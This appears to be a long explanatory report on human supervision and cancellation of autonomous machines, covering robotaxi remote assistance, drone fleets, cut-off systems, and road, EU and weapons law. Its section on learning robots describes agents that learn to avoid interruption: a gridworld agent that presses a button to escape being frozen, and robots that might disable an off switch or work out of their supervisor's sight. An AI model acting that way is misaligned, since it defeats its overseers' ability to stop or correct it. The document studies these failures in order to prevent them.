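If a machine loses its link to a remote supervisor, it becomes fully autonomous unless its designers have programmed another response. Commonly, the supervisor's equipment sends regular messages and the machine stops if they cease, so a broken link has the same effect as a stop command. Ding and colleagues tested this by interrupting their humanoid's connection in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. These results are encouraging but don't establish that it is reliable, because a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have about a 7% chance of passing all 12 trials.

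Designers must choose how long the machine waits before it treats the link as lost. A short wait causes unnecessary stops when the signal drops briefly, but during a two-second wait, a car on a motorway travels about 60 metres while nobody can cancel its actions.

Stopping may also be the wrong response. Many small drones instead climb to a preset height and fly back to where they took off. This works well over open fields, but the drone could hit a crane if its owner set the height too low, or come down in the sea if it took off from a boat that has since moved. Software can also fail to carry out a good plan. In 2010, a US Navy helicopter drone called Fire Scout lost its link to its operators in Maryland and didn't follow its programmed return. It flew 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before they regained control.

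A lost link can affect many machines at once. In August 2023, several Cruise taxis stopped and blocked a street in San Francisco, and the company blamed a music festival for overloading the wireless network. Someone with a jammer could cause this deliberately. A driverless car therefore needs to reach a safe place without help, and should ask remote staff only for things that can wait.

### Automatic cut-offs

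McDermid argues that people can override a machine only if they have the time, knowledge and skill. If they don't, an automatic off switch can replace them, provided simply shutting the machine down is acceptable. His example is a stock exchange that suspends trading in a share when its price moves outside a set range.

An automatic cut-off has to detect the danger reliably, act quickly enough and leave the machine safe. A rocket's cut-off system can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Safety officers traditionally watched each launch and could send a command to destroy a rocket that went off course. In 2017, SpaceX began using an onboard computer for this on its Falcon 9, since a computer can react faster and doesn't need a radio link. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the computer gave the command and the explosives fired, but they weren't powerful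 enough to destroy the rocket promptly, and it took about 40 seconds to break up.

The cut-off, whether automatic or human, also needs its own source of information. MCAS was meant as an automatic protection, but it became a danger because it relied on one faulty sensor. McDermid warns that human control may be an illusion if everything the person knows comes from the machine, as was largely true of the Patriot crews in Iraq. He thinks such a machine needs about as much evidence of safety as one with an automatic off switch.

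Automatic cut-offs are best at enforcing limits that a sensor can measure, such as a maximum speed or the edge of a permitted area. They can't easily detect that a drone is delivering to the wrong house if its speed, height and route are all within limits. A good design can use an automatic cut-off for fast, measurable dangers and leave a human to cancel slower mistakes about what the machine should be doing.

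### Interruptions and learning robots

Interrupting a robot that learns from experience can change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and a human then has to switch the robot off and bring it indoors.

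Suppose a robot earns four points for an hour of sorting indoors and six for an hour of carrying outdoors. If its owner interrupts half of the carrying hours because of rain, before the robot earns anything, carrying averages only three points an hour. The robot then learns to stay inside even on dry days, although the owner only wanted to protect it from the rain. In other circumstances, a robot could learn to avoid its supervisor or disable the off switch.

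Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's own choices by other instructions, such as "go back inside". They call a robot safely interruptible if its own choices still become as good as possible for the original task, despite the interruptions. In symbols, the requirement is that

V\*(h) − V<sup>π</sup>(h) → 0

as the robot gains experience. Here, h is everything it has experienced, including the interruptions, V\* is the best result it could achieve from then on without interruptions, and V<sup>π</sup> is the result its own choices would achieve without them. The robot may ignore some interruptions early on, while it still needs to explore, but the probability that it obeys has to approach 100%.

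Some learning methods meet this definition more easily than others. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the robot will make the best choice next, even if a human makes it do something else. Sarsa, a similar method, uses what the robot really does next, so interruptions distort its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong show that Q-learning is safely interruptible under suitable conditions and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The robot still needs enough experience, and it can't learn to carry boxes outside with any method if someone always turns it back at the door.

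The definition is about what a robot learns from being interrupted, while the off-switch game is about whether the robot has a reason to allow interruption. The definition also describes behavior after unlimited experience, so a robot could meet it and still behave badly during its first year.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea in a simple computer world where a learning program might be frozen on its way to a goal, but could prevent this by making a detour to press a button. A program trained with A2C, a common learning method, learned to press the button. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to several machines learning together. If a passenger keeps braking one car, for example, the car behind may learn to drive too slowly. The paper's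 solution is to leave experiences affected by interruptions out of the learning.

Other researchers want robots to learn from interruptions. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trains robots to treat a human intervention as a penalty, so they learn to avoid whatever prompted it. This makes sense if the human intervened because the robot was about to drop something, but it would recreate the warehouse problem if the human intervened because of rain. A robot might also reduce its penalties by working where its supervisor can't see it.

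A robot whose software stays fixed while it works can't learn the wrong lesson from a cancellation, but its next version can if the maker trains it on records of that work. Those records should include the reason for each cancellation, so that the maker can train on the cancellations that corrected a mistake and leave out those that happened because it started raining or a visitor walked in.

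## One supervisor for many machines

A robot that needs its own full-time supervisor saves little on wages, so companies want each person to look after several. If a supervisor earns $30 an hour, the hourly cost of supervision per robot is $30 with one robot, $3 with ten and $1.50 with 20. Most of the saving therefore comes from the first few robots. Managers of military drones have the same incentive, and Porat and colleagues add that having fewer operators means less training.

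### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can serve. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person then spends on it:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a delivery robot runs for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, the fan-out is 10 ÷ 0.5 + 1 = 21. While the first robot runs, the supervisor can help 20 others for 30 seconds each, then return to the first when it needs help again.

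This is an upper limit because it assumes that the robots take turns perfectly and the supervisor never rests. It also leaves out the time the supervisor needs to understand each new situation. If that adds 15 seconds per robot, the fan-out drops to 14.

The limit is much lower for a supervisor who has to revoke actions. A robot on its way to the wrong building sends no request for help, so the supervisor has to keep checking it. Suppose the supervisor must see a mistake within ten seconds to prevent the harm, and each check takes two seconds. The formula gives 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 robots, with no time left to help any of them.

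A supervisor who checked 21 robots this way would leave each one unwatched for 40 seconds at a time and miss about 70% of such mistakes. In the earlier calculation, raising the miss rate from 30% to 70% reduces the value of the revocable design from 6.52 to 5.08. Full autonomy is worth 4, so the revocable design's advantage over it falls by more than half.

### When many machines need help at once

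Several robots can need the supervisor at the same time. If five stop together and each needs 30 seconds of the supervisor's time, the last one waits two minutes. If all 21 stop together, the last one waits ten minutes and the average wait is five.

Even without a common cause, requests bunch up by chance. In a standard queueing model, where running times and helping times vary randomly around the same averages, the 21 robots wait an average of about 95 seconds for help, even though the supervisor is idle 13% of the time. With ten robots, the average wait is about 19 seconds. Going from ten robots to 21 therefore saves about $1.57 per robot each hour but makes the average wait five times as long.

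Companies can reduce random bunching of help requests by having supervisors share a queue, so that whoever is free takes the next one. Sharing helps much less when a storm or a power cut affects every robot. If the robots then need help every two minutes instead of every ten, the fan-out falls from 21 to 5. If the problem is also confusing and each robot needs a full minute of help, the fan-out falls to 3.

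### Experiments with several vehicles

Porat and colleagues tested how many drones one person could supervise in a simulated control room. Each of the five participants had operated military drones for at least four years. They began with five drones and a paper checklist, viewing one drone's readings at a time. The researchers then displayed all the readings together, with warnings for abnormal ones.

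| Display | Drones | Time to check one drone | Time to detect most faults | Time to notice a drone off its route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, with a paper checklist | 5 | 5 minutes | Late in the fault's development | 3 minutes |
| All together, with warnings | 5 | 2 minutes | 5 seconds | No improvement |
| All together, with warnings | 10 | 2 minutes | 5 seconds | No improvement |

Doubling the number of drones made no noticeable difference, but changing the display made a large one. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the same five people took part each time.

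Porat and colleagues concluded that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones but control the missions and cameras of only three. The figure of 15 refers to monitoring the drones' health, such as their engines and communications. It doesn't show that one person could catch and cancel 15 drones' mistakes, such as a healthy drone flying to the wrong place. The operators were slow to notice drones leaving their routes, and the researchers removed the location readings from the display before testing up to 20 drones.

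The researchers found that a team generally did better than one operator controlling the same number of vehicles. The single operator had an advantage when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, because a team then had to spend time coordinating.

More automation can lengthen interaction time. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a US Air Force simulation in which people supervised one or three vehicles. Participants took longer to plan routes with high automation because they spent time checking the computer's imperfect suggestions. A company that counted only the time needed to press "accept" would overestimate how many vehicles one person could handle.

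Switching between vehicles also takes time. In another simulation that Ruff and Calhoun describe, the display zoomed out from one drone's camera and then in on the next, instead of switching instantly. This helped operators decide where to point the second camera, but the automatic version of the transition took 7.5 seconds. That delay is worthwhile for a surveillance task but too long for cancelling a car's lane change.

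### How robotaxi remote assistance works

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistance staff, who advise or authorise a vehicle without steering it moment by moment. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies with self-driving cars or trucks how they use these staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that Aurora's driverless trucks request help with problems such as an unusual road closure. The staff can advise the trucks but can't steer, brake or accelerate them.

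Motional's reply to the senator describes a typical case:

1. A car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area and stops.
2. It sends remote staff information about the situation and a proposed plan.
3. A staff member approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row.
4. The car checks its surroundings again and carries out the plan only if it finds it safe.

This is an approval-first design for the few decisions the car is unsure about. The car makes its other decisions without asking, and usually no remote worker is watching for mistakes. Waymo told Markey that its staff don't passively monitor cars to identify when to intervene. Tesla's staff can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them a request from the car or its rider. Zoox's staff do monitor the fleet, but the company says they are not "in the loop" until a car asks for help.

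Remote assistance therefore resembles a takeover request much more than a revocation, and it also misses mistakes the car doesn't recognise. Staff can sometimes change a car's plans, and Motional's staff can tell a car to stop in limited circumstances, such as at an emergency scene.

Tesla also lets staff drive a car directly as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can't drive it faster than 10 mph. They can therefore move a stranded car out of the way, but can't stop a dangerous manoeuvre at normal speed. Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. In February 2026, Waymo said it had used the tool only in training.

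Asking a person can also introduce a mistake. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from remote staff and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The companies say their cars reject unsafe advice, but this car didn't, perhaps because it had requested help with something it couldn't determine confidently itself.

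### Staffing, location and delay

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff intervene. They disclosed more about where the staff work and how long signals take to travel between staff and vehicles.

| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
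| Motional | Nevada | 300 milliseconds from car to staff, 80 from staff to car |
| Nuro | United States | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 milliseconds for US staff, 250 for staff abroad |
| Zoox | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Markey's office considers these delays a serious risk because staff could give advice based on an outdated picture. At 30 metres per second, a car travels three metres in the additional 100 milliseconds of delay for Waymo's staff in the Philippines. That could matter a lot to someone steering the car remotely, but it matters much less to someone advising a car that is stationary or can reject the advice. A person usually takes far longer than these delays to become free, look at the scene and answer. Waymo says its cars get an answer in "a matter of seconds" on average,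 and resolve most of their questions themselves before one arrives.

Waymo (2026) gives the clearest staffing figures, with about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person, but some are parked or charging. The fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour a staff member is on duty. If the cars average 15 mph, each person covers about 23 moving cars.

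Those 23 cars don't have an assigned supervisor, because the staff share a queue. Waymo keeps its official ratio of staff to cars and the number of requests confidential. Without the number of requests, outsiders can't tell whether 70 people are plenty on a normal day or barely enough.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

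Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo later told the state regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and that they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. Some reports mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. The car drove on after about 96% of the stops. Waymo cautions that it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it received.

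A long queue was almost certain. If all 829 cars had requested help at once and 70 staff had been free, each person would have had about 12 requests to handle. At 30 seconds a request, the last car would have waited more than five minutes, and it might have needed help again at the next dark junction.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, including one that lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city says it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut, and that its busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded.

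San Francisco's mayor eventually texted Waymo's chief executive about individual cars, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Dispatchers had also struggled to get an effective response from Waymo's hotline during an emergency in June 2025, so the company had some warning that the hotline could fail.

Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to pull over and park, a fleet-wide revocation. Fan-out doesn't limit this kind of revocation, because a single command can reach hundreds of cars. But someone still has to decide to send the command, and Waymo did so more than three and a half hours after firefighters reached the substation. The command didn't clear the streets quickly either, since the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

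Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who answered requests in the order they arrived might therefore have told a car to move when it couldn't. Clearing a jam is a different job from handling one car's request, because someone has to look at the whole street and choose which car to move first.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. That is a fair description of the slow suspension and the hotline, but the confirmation requests were also a design choice. Waymo says it introduced them as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

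### Changes after the power cut

Waymo's main change was to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". This moves the cars from approval-first towards full autonomy there. It should shorten the queue of confirmation requests, and it helps most when staff are busiest, but staff will catch fewer mistakes. Waymo hasn't published how often staff answers changed what a car was going to do, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the confirmations provided.

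Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but couldn't say how many people it had added. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars during the power cut. Waymo said first responders had moved two more, but city records show at least four such incidents. From July 2026, a California law requires companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. This should prevent another 53-minute call, though the person who answers still needs a way to move the car.

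San Francisco wants the state to go further and require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, then test them in exercises with the city. Missy Cummings, who helped run the four-aircraft experiment, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the stoppage showed a need to regulate remote assistance.

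Markey's office says he plans a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, the signal delay and what companies must report. The office's summary doesn't mention how many staff a company needs. This omission is significant because the cars in San Francisco would have waited almost as long even if every staff member had been in California with a perfect connection.

### One pilot with several drones

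Part 107, the US rules for small drones, prohibits one person from being the pilot in charge of more than one drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. The FAA has granted waivers for light shows, in which one pilot may supervise hundreds of drones. The drones follow a rehearsed routine over a closed area, so the pilot can treat them as a single machine and end the whole show if something goes wrong.

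Parcel deliveries are harder to supervise this way, because each drone flies to a different address. In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. A company would have an operations supervisor with overall responsibility and flight coordinators to oversee the flights, instead of a pilot for each drone. A delivery company with the simpler of two types of approval could have up to 100 active drones.

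Capping the size of a fleet doesn't limit how many drones each coordinator watches. A fixed ratio of drones to coordinators would, but it would be crude, since someone who can easily oversee 20 drones in calm weather may struggle with three in a storm. Regulators could instead require a company to simulate a fault in every active drone at once and measure how long it takes the last one to get help.

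## What the law requires and who answers for an action nobody cancelled

Suppose a driverless tractor ploughs towards a public footpath while its supervisor, in an office miles away, is looking at something else. If the law requires only a working stop button, the maker has complied. If it also requires the supervisor to watch and intervene, the supervisor has broken it. If it requires the tractor to be safe without help, the maker has broken it, even though the supervisor wasn't watching. Laws on roads, factories and weapons combine these requirements differently, and much of the newest law doesn't bind anyone yet.

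### The Vienna Convention

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that most European countries have joined, requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. When cars began to steer themselves, governments had to decide whether the drivers still met this requirement. An amendment that took effect in 2016 settled the question for driver assistance. It allows systems that comply with international vehicle standards, and it allows other systems if they can be "overridden or switched off" by the driver.

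Smith (2016), in *Controlling Humans and Machines*, finds it striking that the treaty now protects a driver's authority to disable systems that may be there for safety. He also notes that a system that meets the international standards doesn't have to let the driver override it, and that being able to control a car is different from controlling it. The amendment therefore gives some drivers the power to override but doesn't specify when they should use it.

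A second amendment took effect in July 2022. It treats the requirement for a driver as met while an automated driving system is driving, as long as the system complies with the technical rules and traffic law of the country it is in. A country can therefore allow cars that nobody on board can override, but other countries don't have to accept them.

### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026), from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes them as driving "instead of the driver", whereas drivers using the systems in UN Regulation 171 must keep supervising. The current series of amendments took effect in January 2023 (UNECE, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 2023). It raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs,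 *UN R157*, 2022).

When the car reaches a situation it can't handle, this happens:

1. The car issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. If the driver is watching a film on a built-in screen, the car also has to turn it off, UNECE explains.
2. The car keeps driving for at least ten seconds while it waits for the driver, unless it has a severe fault.
3. If the driver doesn't respond, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop.

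At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the limit the regulation aims for, it needs another 160 metres to stop. If the car detects a problem early enough, the regulation therefore relies on the car itself to prevent a crash, and on the driver mainly to keep it from ending up stationary on a motorway.

The driver can also take over without a request by steering, braking or accelerating. But the regulation allows the car to reduce or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This protects against some wrongful revocations, such as a driver waking up and swerving into a lorry. It could also block a driver who has seen something the car has missed, since the car decides whether the input is dangerous.

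### The 2026 rules on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries held two votes on identical rules because they belong to different treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, a country that applies the rules accepts vehicles approved in other countries that apply them. The United States, China and Canada voted under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition.

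The rules aren't in force yet. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations notified countries of draft Regulation 185, the version under the 1958 agreement (United Nations, 2026). It counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement starts its own process for adopting the rules and can decide not to adopt them if it explains why.

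The UN rules distinguish between systems that need a person ready to take over and systems that don't, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by a vehicle security company. A system that needs one must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, it must bring the car to what the rules call a mitigated risk condition. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that automated systems must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The UN forum also amended about 90 other regulations so that they work for vehicles without conventional driver controls. A passenger in such a vehicle may have no way to override a manoeuvre, so the machine has to make the manoeuvre safe.

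People outside the car may still have some power over it. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs says the system must be able to detect and respond to instructions from people such as police officers, including an order to pull over, and the manufacturer can use remote staff for this. But the group that drafted the rules lists remote assistance among the subjects the rules don't yet cover, and deactivation of the system among those that need more work. The omission of remote assistance is serious because the San Francisco power cut showed how much can depend on remote staff.

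### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The UN rules specify how a car should behave, and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible for its driving. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A maker therefore can't call a car self-driving and also rely on the person in the driving seat to catch its mistakes.

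The Act calls this person the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge isn't guilty of an offence for the way it drives. If the car runs a red light, the regulator pursues the company that obtained the car's authorisation.

| Situation | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | The authorised company |
| The car has issued a takeover request and the time to respond hasn't run out | The authorised company |
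| The time has run out and the person hasn't taken over | The person in the driving seat |
| The person has taken control | The person in the driving seat |

To be authorised, the car has to give the person enough time to take over and deal safely with a person who never responds. The person still has duties other than driving, such as being sober enough to take over and having insurance. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the vehicle.

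The immunity covers criminal offences, not compensation. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must pay people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the maker. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to prove whether the software or the supervisor was at fault. The government plans to bring the whole 2024 scheme into operation in the second half of 2027.

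Germany's 2021 law on driverless cars instead requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the car remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor must deactivate the car immediately when it signals that this is necessary. Because the car's signal triggers this duty, the arrangement resembles a takeover request more than a revocation.

### Machines in the European Union

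Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the nearest thing to a general law of revocable autonomy. It requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must, as far as is appropriate, be able to "disregard, override or reverse" a system's output, and to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. A button that cuts the power might not be enough for a balancing robot, which could fall.

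Article 14 also requires makers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article makes the overseer personally liable for missing a mistake.

The requirements don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as safety systems for road traffic control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Act excludes military systems. It also leaves most requirements for cars and aircraft to their own legislation, so Article 14 won't directly give a robotaxi passenger a right to a stop button.

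The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific about machines that move by themselves, such as the tractor. It treats supervision as "non-permanent" remote monitoring, so the supervisor may not always be watching. The tractor has to alert its supervisor to dangerous situations, including imminent ones. The supervisor can start it, stop it or send it to a safe position, but can't use the supervisory function to drive it. The tractor must not operate unless that function is active.

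These provisions suit one person supervising several machines, because the machines alert that person when they need attention. However, a machine can't alert anyone to a person it hasn't detected. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring the machine itself to be safe for people in its working area, for example with barriers or sensors. The supervisor's stop command is an additional protection.

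### Weapons

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The definition, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, so a weapon still counts as autonomous even if a person can override it.

An operator-supervised weapon has to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before it causes unacceptable damage. This is stricter than requiring a stop button, because the button also has to work in time. A missile that nobody can call back after launch could still qualify as operator-supervised if the operator had a real chance to stop the launch.

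For autonomous weapons in general, the Directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack or be able to cancel it. A commander can exercise this judgment beforehand, by choosing where and when to use the weapon. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it has to stop or request further instructions. Makers also have to give trained operators clear information about the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching it on and off.

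Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The Directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from these approvals, including those that target objects such as missiles to defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. The exemption is understandable, since such weapons have existed for decades and a crew under attack has little time. But these attacks also leave the operator the least time to use the override. The Patriot shootings in Iraq show that an override is weak protection when the crew believes a friendly aircraft is a missile.

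Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, propose combining several kinds of control:

- **Limits on the weapon.** Commanders can restrict its targets, the area it works in and how long it operates, and engineers can give it ways to shut down safely.
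- **Limits on the surroundings.** Commanders can use it only where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out.
- **Supervision.** A person can watch the weapon and intervene when necessary.

If a weapon can attack only missiles, over empty sea, for the next hour, a mistake is less likely to kill civilians even if the supervisor misses it. Boulanin and colleagues consider such limits necessary because the weapon's surroundings trigger it, so its user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when. They argue that the law already requires users to be reasonably certain of an attack's effects and able to limit them. Being able to cancel an attack helps users limit its effects but does little to help them predict those effects.

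A revocable weapon can meet the Directive and still fail a stricter standard, "meaningful human control". Smith explains that the campaigners who introduced this term wanted a person to have adequate information, take a positive action and be accountable for each attack. On his reading, a person who merely fails to stop an attack doesn't count as having decided on it. A failure to cancel therefore couldn't authorize an attack, though it could authorize a lane change.

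### Whether the power to cancel makes a person responsible

Someone who agrees to supervise a machine and has a working way to stop it is responsible for failing to do so, just as a lifeguard answers for a drowning they could have prevented. This gives supervisors a reason to pay attention, and it means a company or an army can't blame every accident on the machine. Boulanin and colleagues record that governments discussing autonomous weapons at the UN agreed in 2019 that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

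That principle rules out blaming the machine but doesn't determine which person to blame. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, thinks people too often blame the nearest one. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where confusing equipment contributed to the operators' mistakes.

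Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility help show when each view applies. A person must have the freedom, knowledge and ability to make a decision, and must be able to foresee its consequences. The lifeguard argument is fair when a supervisor meets these conditions. If the supervisor had only half a second to act, or a display that showed a friendly aircraft as a missile, they had the power to cancel only in theory, and Elish's criticism applies.

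### Arizona v. Vasquez

The criminal case over the Uber crash in Tempe tests both arguments. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

It was reasonable to hold the operator responsible for watching television instead of the road, because an attentive operator would probably have had time to act. Elish's argument would clearly apply if the offence had been failing to respond to the car's alert, which came too late for anyone to prevent the crash.

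It was less reasonable to charge only her. Uber's decisions about staffing, monitoring and emergency braking left little protection against an inattentive operator. Managers made those decisions over months, with far more time to think than the operator had on the road. Elish is right about where the blame went. The operator's responsibility doesn't reduce Uber's, because an accident can have several causes that people should have prevented.

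The case would have been much harder if the operator had been watching the road but, after hours of uneventful driving, still missed a pedestrian in the dark. Boredom makes such lapses predictable, so the company that designed the job would deserve most of the blame. Because the case ended in a plea, no jury considered how much attention the law can expect from such an operator.

### Placing liability on the maker or operator

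Civil courts can divide the blame between a driver and a manufacturer. In 2025, a Florida jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility for a crash to the driver and one-third to Tesla. The driver was using Autopilot when he reached for a dropped phone and hit a parked car, killing a young woman. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Dividing the blame was better than blaming only one of them, but it took six years and a trial.

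*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), by William Widen and Philip Koopman, proposes that the law expect the software to drive as carefully as a person, and that the manufacturer pay if it doesn't. The person supervising the car would have at least ten seconds after a takeover request before becoming liable. If the car doesn't detect its own mistake, it sends no request, so a court would still have to decide when the supervisor should have noticed.

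A new EU directive on defective products makes it easier to claim against the maker. It covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the technical evidence is too hard for them to obtain. A maker could still argue that its machine was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and that the supervisor caused the accident. A separate proposal on liability for AI would have helped with claims based on carelessness, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

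In an article for the Lieber Institute, Carey proposes holding commanders responsible for their decisions about where and when a weapon may act by itself. Each area on the map would be marked with a commander's name, a risk rating and an expiry time. After a wrong strike, investigators could ask whether the commander had classified the area correctly and whether the weapon should have been certified. Devitt similarly proposes that commanders authorise actions in advance, after studying simulations slowed down or sped up to a pace that people can follow. Both proposals hold people responsible for decisions they had time to make. But if commanders have to sign off on the weapon too, they could be blamed for failures that only its maker could have discovered, which would create a new moral crumple zone.

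Making companies pay would give them a reason to fix weak displays and unrealistic staffing, which supervisors can't change. A common objection is that supervisors would become careless. This is a limited problem for employees, because an employer can still discipline or dismiss someone who watches television at work. It is more serious for car owners, who have no employer. The UK addresses this by calling a car self-driving only if its owner doesn't need to monitor it.

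Even then, the law can discourage a person from intervening. Under the UK Act, someone who lets the car continue has immunity, but someone who seizes the wheel becomes the driver and answers for what follows. Seizing the wheel was right if the car was about to hit a cyclist, but if the car had the situation under control, the person may have committed an offence by swerving. People who aren't sure therefore have a legal reason to do nothing. Their hesitation prevents some wrongful revocations but also some useful ones, so courts should judge an intervention by what the person could reasonably have believed at the time.

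Applying any of these rules requires evidence. The 2026 UN rules require automated vehicles to record safety-related data, according to WAM. For an action that a supervisor could have cancelled, investigators would need to know when the machine reported it, what the supervisor's screen showed, and when any command arrived. The vehicle's data can't show whether a remote supervisor was busy with another vehicle then, so the company would have to keep control room records too.
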